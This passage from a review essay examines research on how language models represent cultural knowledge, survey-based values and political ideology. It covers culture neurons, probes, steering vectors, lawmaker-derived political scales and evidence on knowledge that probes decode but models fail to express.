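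Name length may also explain a result that Cho and colleagues found puzzling. Questions about North and South Korea had little overlap when asked in Korean (0.10 in the southern variety and 0.04 in the northern), but much more in English, Spanish and Chinese. In the southern variety, North Korea overlapped well with the United States, the United Kingdom and China, which all have two-syllable names in Korean, as North Korea usually does. South Korea was closer to Spain and Mexico, whose names have three syllables. This fits the explanation if the questions used South Korea's longer formal name.

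Translation changes nearly every token and its position, so low overlap between languages was likely from the start. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the features, so the study also does not show which ones carry cultural knowledge.

### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to remove language from the comparison. They looked at neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward half of each layer. For each neuron, they measured the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active, rescaled the shares to sum to one, and calculated the entropy

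$$-\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

With six languages, a neuron equally active in all of them has an entropy of 1.79. One active on 60% of Persian tokens and 4% of the tokens in each other language has an entropy of 0.96. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy count as language neurons. The researchers found culture neurons in the same way, using texts about six cultures, and then removed any that were also language neurons.

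On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, mostly in the upper layers. Namazifard and Galke call these pure culture neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, switching them off made the model worse at predicting the cultural texts, by about 76% as much as switching off all culture neurons did. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The subtraction may not remove every neuron that responds to language. The language neurons were identified using Wikipedia, and the culture neurons using a collection that includes poetry, slang, dialect and proverbs. A neuron that responds to informal Persian could be missing from the first set and present in the second, and would then count as a pure culture neuron. Switching it off would also make the model worse at predicting Persian slang, whether or not the neuron holds any knowledge of Iran. One could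 measure this effect by repeating the procedure with Persian news articles in place of the cultural texts and counting how many neurons remain.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using English questions about 16 countries. They scored each neuron by $n \cdot \partial P / \partial n$, its activation $n$ times the rate at which the probability $P$ of the correct answer changes with $n$. This approximates the effect on $P$ of switching the neuron off. They then subtracted the neuron's score on the answer options alone, without the question. They also excluded neurons that mattered for simple reading exercises about named countries, such as finding where a person did an internship, because these neurons may only track the country's name.

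Switching off the remaining neurons, under 1% of the total, cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on cultural questions from 64.2% to 37.9% (guessing gives 25%). Switching off random neurons cut it only to 63.6%. The test questions covered different topics from those used to find the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding neurons are not purely cultural, because switching them off also cut accuracy on general commonsense questions, from 76.7% to 52.0%. Switching off random neurons cut it to 72.8%.

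Yamamoto and colleagues looked for neurons tied to single countries. Switching off those for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The questions were in English, so the language of the prompt can't explain the link between Mexico and Spain. The link could still come from Spanish loanwords or from Spanish texts about both countries in the training data.

The two studies differ on where such neurons are. Yamamoto and colleagues found them mainly in the early and middle layers. They also could not reproduce the entropy method's results on Gemma 3 12B, where the neurons it selected had a negligible effect on answers to cultural questions. They suggest that these neurons respond to word patterns typical of a culture's texts, which would fit the concern about slang and dialect.

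### Country as a stand-in for culture

All these studies use a country or a language as the label for a culture. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that country labels obscure differences within a country. A method can also predict these labels from any clue that identifies the country, whether or not the clue is cultural. For example, the features that Khanuja and colleagues' method ties most closely to Russia concern sanctions and international relations, which help predict the label "Russia" but contain little about how people there live.

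Coverage is also uneven. The requirement of 500 web statements excluded Indonesia and all of South America and sub-Saharan Africa from the 22 countries. Namazifard and Galke use one culture per language, which groups all English speakers together.

Country labels are least suitable for customs that belong to a minority or cross a border. In a data set labelled by country, a statement about the Chinese Indonesian custom of first declining a gift would have the label "Indonesia", and a probe that predicted "China" would be counted as wrong.

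## Probing for values

Researchers who probe for values usually take their labels from surveys. These labels reflect the values people report, so a probe for the model's own leaning needs different labels, as in the example of the Indonesian gift.

### Three labels for one survey question

The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. Dang and colleagues show how to turn a question about religion into a dilemma in which a company may replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. A researcher could build three different probes from this material.

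| What the probe is for | Prompt | Label | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported values | The survey question, asked about people in Vietnam | Vietnam's average answer in one survey wave | New countries |
| The value a text expresses | The dilemma followed by one of its two options | Religious or secular, according to the option | New dilemmas |
| The model's own leaning | The dilemma with no country or persona | The probability that the model picks the secular option | New dilemmas |

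A probe for reported values has few independent cases, because each country has only one average per survey wave. Even if the probe succeeds on new countries, it may rely on general features such as region and wealth, as with the US county statistics. Prompts that name a country also provide evidence only about reported values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses such prompts to compare four recent models with survey answers from 13 countries.

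If the labels record the model's own leaning and the model always picks the secular option, every label is the same and the probe has nothing to fit. The researcher therefore needs a graded label, such as a probability, and the probe will work best where the model's choices vary. The order of the options also has to vary, because otherwise a last-layer probe could succeed on any question by detecting only the answer letter, A or B.

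A probe fitted on prompts that name countries will return a score for any text, including a recipe. Its score for a prompt that names no country might fall between Denmark's and Vietnam's, but that score is evidence of the model's leaning only if it predicts what the model goes on to choose.

How researchers summarise survey answers also matters. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) reduces each question to a choice between two words, as in "Religion is _ to me", and labels each country with its majority answer. A country where 51% of people call religion important then gets the same label as one where 99% do.

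### Survey questions as dilemmas

Dang and colleagues built 600 dilemmas in English from the ten survey questions behind the cultural map. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote candidates set in families, workplaces and legal disputes, and the researchers chose among them. They tested three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and tried to shift each one towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

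For each dilemma, they read the model's raw scores for the two answer letters and computed

$$P = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

where $z_+$ belongs to the secular-rational or self-expression option and $z_-$ to its opposite. They then stretched the average $P$ to the range of the survey question. If the model gives the secular options an average probability of 0.8, its answer about the importance of God becomes 10 − 9 × 0.8, or 2.8.

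This conversion treats confidence as strength of conviction. A person who rates the importance of God at 4 might choose the secular option in every dilemma, and a model that did the same would score 1. A model that always picked the letter A would score about 5.5, because the researchers randomised the order of the options. All three models appeared more secular and more self-expressive on the dilemmas than on direct survey questions, and the conversion may be partly why.

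The researchers also tested the dilemmas on 65 Vietnamese respondents, who answered the ten survey questions and three matching dilemmas for each. The rank correlation between survey and dilemma answers was 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for respect for authority and 0.57 for homosexuality. Dang and colleagues report that six of the ten questions passed at least one significance test, but one of the six, trust in other people, had a correlation of −0.30, the opposite of the intended direction. Of the five questions on the self-expression axis, only homosexuality had a significant correlation in the intended direction. The sample is small and from one country, but the results give little reason to trust the dilemmas as a measure of that axis.

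To steer the models, the researchers took the hidden states for a situation followed by each of its two options, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The resulting direction comes from the values the texts express, not from the model's own choices, and contains no information about any country. They added this direction at four layers, with or without a prompt describing a person from the target country (a persona). The table gives the model's distance from each country's survey position on the map, first without a persona or steering, then with a detailed persona and steering.

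| Model | Denmark | India | Mexico | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.14 → 1.63 | 3.66 → 0.75 | 3.90 → 1.60 | 3.05 → 1.67 |
| Llama | 1.71 → 1.30 | 2.45 → 1.86 | 2.65 → 2.05 | 1.80 → 1.14 |
| Qwen | 2.08 → 0.48 | 3.59 → 0.63 | 3.81 → 0.59 | 2.97 → 0.30 |

These results show that the models' answers can be shifted, but not that the models have learned what people in the four countries value. The detailed persona gives the country's average survey answers. The Mexican persona, for example, believes that God is "Extremely important". (The personas also describe the typical Dane as not very happy and the typical Mexican as not at all happy, which looks like a reversed scale.) The researchers also used the survey position to choose the steering strength for each country, picking the strength that brought the model closest to it on a set of validation dilemmas. The short prompt is a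 better test of knowledge because it says only that the model is a person born and living in the country. It brought the model significantly closer to the survey position in just one of twelve cases.

### Why pushing one value moves another

Steering along one axis of the map also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement and measure it as

$$E = \frac{|\text{movement along the other axis}|}{|\text{movement along the intended axis}|}$$

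With steering alone, $E$ averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. An $E$ of 0.75 means that moving a model one unit towards self-expression also moves it 0.75 units along the axis between traditional and secular-rational values.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror a correlation found among people. Across countries, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, so societies that rank high on self-expression tend to be more secular. Choenni and Shutova's experiments lend this some support. Llama 3 8B did not reliably give the majority US answer to 117 of 237 survey questions. When the prompt included five other questions with their US answers, the model moved closer to the majority on 73% of the 117. It may have inferred one value from others. But the method that worked best chose examples with similar wording, such as "Friends are important" for a question about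 family, so the model could just have copied their answers.

The other reading is that the steering direction also affects something the two axes share, such as how permissive or strict the wording is. A rough calculation favours this reading. If countries are equally spread along both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit further towards self-expression is on average 0.47 units more secular. The models' ratios are at least one and a half times that. The correlation would also leave an angle of about 39° between the paths of models steered towards self-expression and towards secular-rational values, but the two paths nearly coincide in the published plots.

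Results for the separate settings support the same conclusion. At a moderate strength, the self-expression direction moved Qwen towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas (+0.15) and towards survival values in legal ones (−0.22), so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding the persona cut Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53. If a model had simply learned the human correlation, the link should be steadier.

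Some of the entanglement may come from how the researchers placed the models on the map. They used factor analysis, in which an answer to one question can affect both coordinates. If, for example, the question on homosexuality counts a third as much towards the secular-rational coordinate as towards self-expression, steering that changed only this answer would give an $E$ of 0.33. Reporting the change in each of the ten answers would show how much of the effect arises this way. To separate the two main interpretations, one could remove what the self-expression direction shares with the secular-rational one and steer again. If the model still moved along both axes, later layers would be linking the values themselves.

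The same problem arises in political research. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single left–right axis can confound several concepts, and they learn a separate direction for each dimension. They assume that the dimensions do not overlap inside the model, whereas Dang and colleagues found that the dimensions of the cultural map do overlap.

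How well a direction separates two groups also depends on the method used to find it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republicans from Democrats. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.945, but the difference of means at the same layer reached only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, though the logistic probe also uses a single direction. A simpler explanation is that the difference of means ignores how the numbers in a hidden state vary together, so variation unrelated to party obscures the difference between the parties.

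### A political scale read from lawmakers' names

The clearest case of a value-like scale in hidden states comes from American politics. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They used the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

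They probed attention heads, which work in parallel within the attention part of each layer. They fitted a separate ridge regression to each head, of which Llama 2 has 1,024. For held-out lawmakers, the rank correlation between the best head's predictions and the actual scores was 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes. With shuffled labels, the best head's correlation was about 0.15.

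Party membership accounts for much of this. Suppose two parties are equally large, their scores do not overlap, and the probe never confuses them. If $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the rank correlation inside each party, the overall correlation is

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

A probe that separated the parties but ordered the members within each party at random would therefore score 0.75. Llama 2's score of 0.854 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties, so the probe does recover some information about ideology beyond party membership, but much less than the overall score suggests.

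As a control, Nourji's Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), used a prompt that asked the model only to reverse the letters of a politician's name. Probes still reached scores of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5, roughly what knowing the politician's party would give. The hidden states evidently contain facts about named politicians even when the task is unrelated to politics.

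Kim and colleagues also tested their probes on news outlets, which were not in the training data. They prompted the models to write as each of 400 US outlets and applied the lawmaker probes without refitting them. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720 with politically balanced panels' ratings of the outlets' slant. This is stronger evidence than the score on held-out lawmakers, since news outlets have no voting record and belong to no party in Congress. It shows that the models represent conservative politicians and conservative outlets in a similar way. The probes could still be detecting an outlet's reputation, because the prompt names the outlet.

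The same probes are weak evidence of the models' own political leaning. When the three models wrote essays without a persona on issues such as abortion, the average probe reading for each was slightly conservative (0.05 to 0.14). Yet when the models stated an opinion without steering, GPT-4o rated the texts as liberal on average. The prompts differed, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But the probe's zero point comes from lawmakers' votes and may not mark neutrality in an essay.

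### An American scale abroad

Kim and colleagues applied the lawmaker probes to 411 parties outside the United States, again without refitting, and compared the predictions with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a database of political parties. The overall rank correlation fell to 0.531. Within individual countries, the correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some others.

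The national figures are rough because most countries have few parties. With five parties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. Party names may also help the probe. A name such as "Conservative" or "Labour" reveals a lot about a party's position, especially to a model trained mostly on English, so static word vectors would be a good baseline here too.

Nourji instead fitted new probes to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores calculated from their votes in much the same way.

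| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The probes did well on American politicians from the same years, so age does not explain the lower scores. The models' training data probably contains less about most European members, and a left–right scale may fit the Parliament's politics less well.

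The heads that best predicted ideology were largely the same for both legislatures. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings came from the name-reversal task. This overlap shows where the information is but not whether it has the same form, because a head could represent American and European politics along different directions and still rank high for both. Applying the American probes directly to the European members would test whether the directions are shared.

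Steering seems to carry over better between languages than probes do between countries. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding differences of means at attention heads shifts models' political positions across languages.

### How steady prompted answers are

Studies of hidden states often compare their findings with the model's answers to survey questions. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how far those answers can be trusted. They asked models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey and scored the answers in three ways: by the probability of the answer letter, by the probability of the full answer text, and by sampling ten written replies.

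They then changed details that should not affect the answers. One prompt started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and another gave an unrelated example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels or replaced letters with digits. Answers changed considerably under all three scoring methods. Scoring the full answer text gave the most stable results, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. For some models, switching between the token "A" and the token for "A" with a space before it changed more than half of the answers.

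Noise of this kind limits how closely a probe can match prompted answers. If answers to two wordings of the same questions correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect measure of what both wordings capture would correlate with either set of answers at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A probe and a prompted answer may therefore disagree because the answer is unreliable.

Shen and colleagues also found that naming a country in the prompt generally brought the models' answers closer to that country's survey results, though written replies moved less than the probabilities did. To test whether values predict behaviour, they had GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenarios with two opposing actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home, and asked each model to rate the actions. The correlation between a model's ratings and its survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and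 0.3.

They conclude that current methods give limited insight into how models behave. The scenarios could also be at fault, since GPT-4 checked them and no people took the test. Among the Vietnamese respondents in Dang and colleagues' study, correlations between survey answers and choices in dilemmas ranged from −0.30 to 0.65, with a median of only about 0.17. Those figures compare people with one another on a single question, so they aren't directly equivalent to the model results, but they suggest that the link between stated values and choices can be weak in people too.

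### Accurate positions and inaccurate histories

A model can also give good answers about a country today and poor ones about its past. Daryani and colleagues compared four models with survey results for 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. Countries lie on average 0.40 units from the centre of the study's version of the map. Naming a country moved the models' answers 0.39 to 0.55 units from their default, to positions fairly close to the latest survey.

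| Model | Distance from latest survey | Lag in years | Share of change captured | Reversals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0 of 6 |

The lag is the average number of years between the latest survey and the survey that best matches the model's answer when the prompt gives no year. The share of change is the median for ten countries whose survey results moved steadily in one direction. Results for six other countries, including Indonesia, reversed direction during the period, and the models rarely reproduced the reversal. In four stable countries, the models' answers changed more than the survey results did.

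Most countries became more secular and more self-expressive over these decades, so a model could get the direction right by applying the same trend everywhere. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements among the periods between surveys. If the model tracked when each country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis. Qwen captured the largest share of the change but showed no sign of tracking its timing.

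A probe with labels from only the latest survey would miss this failure. A probe with labels from every wave would be worth building, but it would need a baseline that gives each country its average position across all years, like Barenholtz's country averages for coordinates. Daryani and colleagues point out that a model may hold historical information that simply mentioning the year does not bring out.

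### Is there a stable representation of values?

Directions fitted to lawmakers' votes also rank news outlets and the parties of several other countries. A memorised list of American politicians could not do this, which suggests that the directions capture something more general. Arif and colleagues found that distances between hidden states for different countries correlate with the distances between those countries in the World Values Survey. Steering along political directions also changes what models write in a fairly predictable way. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the strength of steering correlated with the slant of the text at 0.38 to 0.61.

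However, these directions behave differently from one task to the next. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along the same kind of direction in three political tasks. According to Nourji's summary, the effect carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voters' preferences. When Tam removed the partisan direction from Llama 3.1, the model still continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative objection and "Repealing Obamacare would" with a liberal one. Either the direction missed some of the partisan information, or later layers rebuilt what Tam had removed.

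On balance, the evidence supports the view that language models have a fairly stable representation of where well-known politicians, news outlets and parties stand, at least in English-speaking countries. This is a representation of reported values, or reputations. The evidence that models stably represent a leaning of their own is much weaker. A convincing demonstration would fit a direction to a model's choices in one set of dilemmas and use it to predict the model's choices in new settings and languages, whatever the order of the options. Even that would not settle whether the leaning amounts to a belief.

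## When a probe reads knowledge that the model does not express

Probes sometimes recover information that is missing from a model's answers, as in the Bank of England's comparison on US county statistics. For cultural knowledge, the broadest evidence comes from *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, the study of mythology in 18 open models, which found a wide gap between probe scores and answers. Such a gap can arise because the model encodes the answer but fails to produce it, or because the probe and the question require different knowledge.

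### Gods and spirits from ten cultures

The researchers took 27 roles, such as sun god, divine smith and forest spirit, from an index of motifs in folk literature. They listed a figure for each role in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian mythology, which gave 270 pairs of role and culture. The divine smith, for instance, is Hephaestus in Greek mythology, Ilmarinen in Finnish and Ptah in Egyptian.

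They then measured three things:

- **Probe.** The model read a sentence of the form "Ilmarinen embodies the role of" followed by the role. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the name and fitted a ridge classifier to predict which of the ten cultures it came from.
- **Multiple choice.** The question gave a culture and a role, and the options were the ten figures who fill that role in the ten cultures.
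- **Free answer.** The model got the culture and the role without options, in five different wordings. A case counted as correct if at least three of the five replies contained the right name or a close spelling.

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
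| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Guessing would score 0.10 on the probe's task. The text baseline, a classifier that uses only short sequences of letters in the names, scored 0.60. It did this well because many names look Finnish or Japanese even to someone who knows no mythology. Seventeen of the 18 probes beat the text baseline by a statistically significant margin.

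The researchers sorted every case by whether the probe identified the culture and whether the model gave the right name. The table shows the average share of cases in each group, using the study's labels. The paper gives the two averages for wrong names, and the two for right names can be calculated from the average probe score.

| | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | Preserved, 14% | Decoding-suppressed, 65% |
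| Probe wrong | Surface luck, 3% | Representationally flat, 18% |

"Decoding-suppressed" was the largest group in every model. (The shares imply that models named the right figure in only 17% of cases, not 26%, so they seem to come from a different scoring of the answers.)

To find where the names get lost, the researchers used activation patching on pairs of prompts that asked for the same role in two cultures. One layer at a time, they replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with that of the other and checked whether the model preferred the other culture's name. The swap made little difference in early layers. In the median model, it worked best 89% of the way through the network, where the model preferred the other culture's name in 75% of pairs.

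The paper also uses the logit lens, which takes the step that converts the model's final hidden states into token probabilities and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. The right name began to appear as the top guess only in the last 12% of layers. The paper concludes that the failure is "at readout, not at representation", and recommends output-side fixes, such as retrieval, over further training on texts from neglected cultures.

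### Recognising a name and recalling it

The probe tests recognition, since it receives a name and picks one of ten cultures. The free-answer task tests recall, since the model receives a culture and a role and has to produce a name. Many people would recognise "Ilmarinen" as Finnish, if only from the spelling, without being able to name the Finnish smith god.

The probe cannot test knowledge of the role. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, and the name comes first in the sentence, so the hidden states over "Ilmarinen" are the same whatever role follows. A model that had learned that Ilmarinen is Finnish, but not that he is a smith, could get a perfect probe score and still have no basis for naming him when asked for the smith. The study would count this as suppressed knowledge, although the model had never learned the missing fact. More training on Finnish texts would be the right remedy,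 contrary to the paper's advice.

The sorting does not help to separate these possibilities. On average, the probe was right in 79% of cases and the models gave the wrong name in 83%. If these were independent, both would happen in 66% of cases, and the study reports 65%. The models gave the right name roughly 18% of the time when the probe was right and 14% when it was wrong. These are rough calculations from rounded averages, but they suggest that whether a probe can decode a figure's culture barely predicts whether the model can name the figure.

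Some of the probe's success may also come from memorisation. Nearly 50 of the 270 entries share their name with another entry from the same culture. Loki, for example, appears as the Norse thief of fire, shape-shifter and devil figure. The researchers mention no grouping by name, so Loki could appear in both the training and the test set with an identical hidden state. This could add at most about five points to the probe's score. It would also help the text baseline, so it affects the comparison between the probe and the baseline less than the gap between the probe and the model's answers.

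Many of the free questions have more than one reasonable answer. The study's answer for the supreme sky god in Norse mythology is Thor, although the paper notes that the chief sky god is Odin. Its answer for the Norse magic weapon is the sword Gram, so a model that named Thor's hammer, Mjölnir, would be marked wrong. Egyptian mythology has no thief of fire, so the study lists the answer as "Prometheus-equivalent". The models did best on roles that popular reference works link to a single figure, and almost never gave the expected name for roles such as "repeated transformation".

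The wrong answers don't look like suppressed knowledge either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, models replace culturally specific names with those of dominant traditions, but a model with a fixed Greek substitute for the Finnish name should have been more consistent.

### What patching and multiple choice can settle

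A late peak in patching is expected in any model. After the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt completely determines the next token, so swapping it there reproduces the other prompt's prediction. Six of the 18 models peaked at exactly this point. Patching a late layer may therefore copy an answer that the model has already formed, and it doesn't show why other answers never form. The test also used only 20 pairs of prompts per model, and the figure for Qwen 3.6 27B is an estimate from the logit lens.

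If models retrieved the right names and then suppressed them, the logit lens might show the names appearing in the middle layers and vanishing later. In most models, however, the right name was the top guess in fewer than 25% of cases at every layer, and the models gave it in about 25% of their answers. The lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in another format, so this result is only weak evidence against suppression.

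The probe's score is not an upper limit on what a model knows. Five of the 18 models chose the right name in multiple choice more often than the probe identified the culture. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.95 in multiple choice, while its probe scored 0.69. The four Gemma 4 models had the lowest probe scores, yet the two largest gave more correct free answers than any other model. Their small gap between probe and output, which the paper presents as the mildest case of suppression, is partly due to a poor probe.

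The probe chooses among ten labels while the model has to answer freely, which could make the comparison unfair. To address this, the researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice test with the same chance level as the probe. The models averaged 0.67 on it and scored 41 points lower without the options. The researchers conclude from this drop that the main failure happens while the model generates the name.

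The multiple-choice results show that models can use the link between a name and its culture in their output, so the probe is reading information that the model can use. But multiple choice is another test of recognition. All ten options fill the same role, so to find the Finnish smith, the model only has to pick the Finnish name. According to the paper, only the association measured by the probe can solve the task.

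A harder version of the question would be to pick the smith from a list of ten figures from Finnish mythology. A model that chose Ilmarinen but could not name him without the list would have the fact and fail to recall it, while one that guessed at random would lack the fact.

The multiple-choice errors on Roman figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. About half were choices of the Greek counterpart, which the researchers interpret as a collapse onto the dominant tradition. But five of the figures, including Prometheus and Apollo, have the same name in the Greek and Roman lists. If the options contained both copies of a name, choosing between them at random could explain about half of these errors.

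The study has some better evidence of unreliable recall. The researchers asked 12 models each question in ten English wordings, and the right name came up at least once in 45% of cases. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since a model that keeps naming famous Finnish figures will sometimes name the right one. But the models can evidently produce many of the names they usually fail to give.

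### Scoring the same answers from inside and outside

A fairer comparison gives the probe and the model the same task. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this by defining knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question $q$, a set of plausible answers, and any function $S$ that scores an answer using information from the model. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to $S$, is the share of pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

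$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, a_{\text{correct}}) > S(q, a_{\text{incorrect}})}{\text{number of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ gives a higher average than every external score, by more than a margin $\Delta$ that allows for chance:

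$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S \text{ external}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
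| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually write "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above the others. This comparison uses only the order of the probe's scores. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have classified all six answers as incorrect.

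This design avoids the main problem of the mythology study. Every score applies to the same question with the same candidate answers, so neither side has an easier task. The wrong answers mostly come from the model itself, so they are ones it is prone to give. A probe that only detected that "BMW" is a company, or that the model was uncertain, would not rank the answers correctly.

The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, on other questions, most of which the model could answer. The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and every type of question. Its advantage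 over the best external score averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

For 9% of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

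As with the US county statistics, the probe still has an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers, here to about 2,000 questions of the same four types. It could have learned general rules, such as that a product's name often includes its manufacturer's, and this rule alone would favour Volvo in the example. The rule is less useful for authors and record labels, where the probe also did better, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result. A classifier trained on the three external scores and the wording of the answers would be a good control. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three.

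For the mythology data, this method would score "Ilmarinen", "Ukko" and "Hephaestus" as answers to the question about the Finnish smith. A probe could then succeed only if the hidden states contained information about both the culture and the role.

### Facts that surface only in some contexts

In every test by Gekhman and colleagues, the best external score came from asking the model whether an answer was true, and it was far better than the probability of the model writing that answer. Some knowledge that looks hidden when a model generates an answer can therefore be found by asking the model to judge the answer instead.

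Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models store facts that they do not express. They did not use hidden states, so they could include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question placed there. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four short questions without the article. Two were direct, and two were reversed to ask for the item that comes first in the source text. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there.

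By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not give directly. The models answered fewer reversed questions correctly than direct ones, but they did no worse on reversed questions when the format was multiple choice.

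Questions about mythology are typically reversed. A reference work usually starts with the name ("Ilmarinen is a smith"), while the free-answer task requires the model to produce the name. Calderon and colleagues would predict high scores in multiple choice and low scores in free answers, without any mechanism specific to culture. They also found that in the leading models, rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but much harder to recall, with a difference that often exceeded 25 percentage points. If that holds for small open models too, it could explain why they do worse on Finnish gods than on Greek ones.

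Their definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 93% of the time, with independent failures, would be counted as knowing only 75% of the facts. The article text may also help the model infer facts it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

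Calderon and colleagues suggest that the "hidden knowledge" described in earlier work may be knowledge that a suitable prompt can bring out. If so, a probe is one of several ways to find it, and often not the easiest.

### Naming a country and implying it

Models are also more likely to output information about a country when the prompt names the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o output "orange" when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

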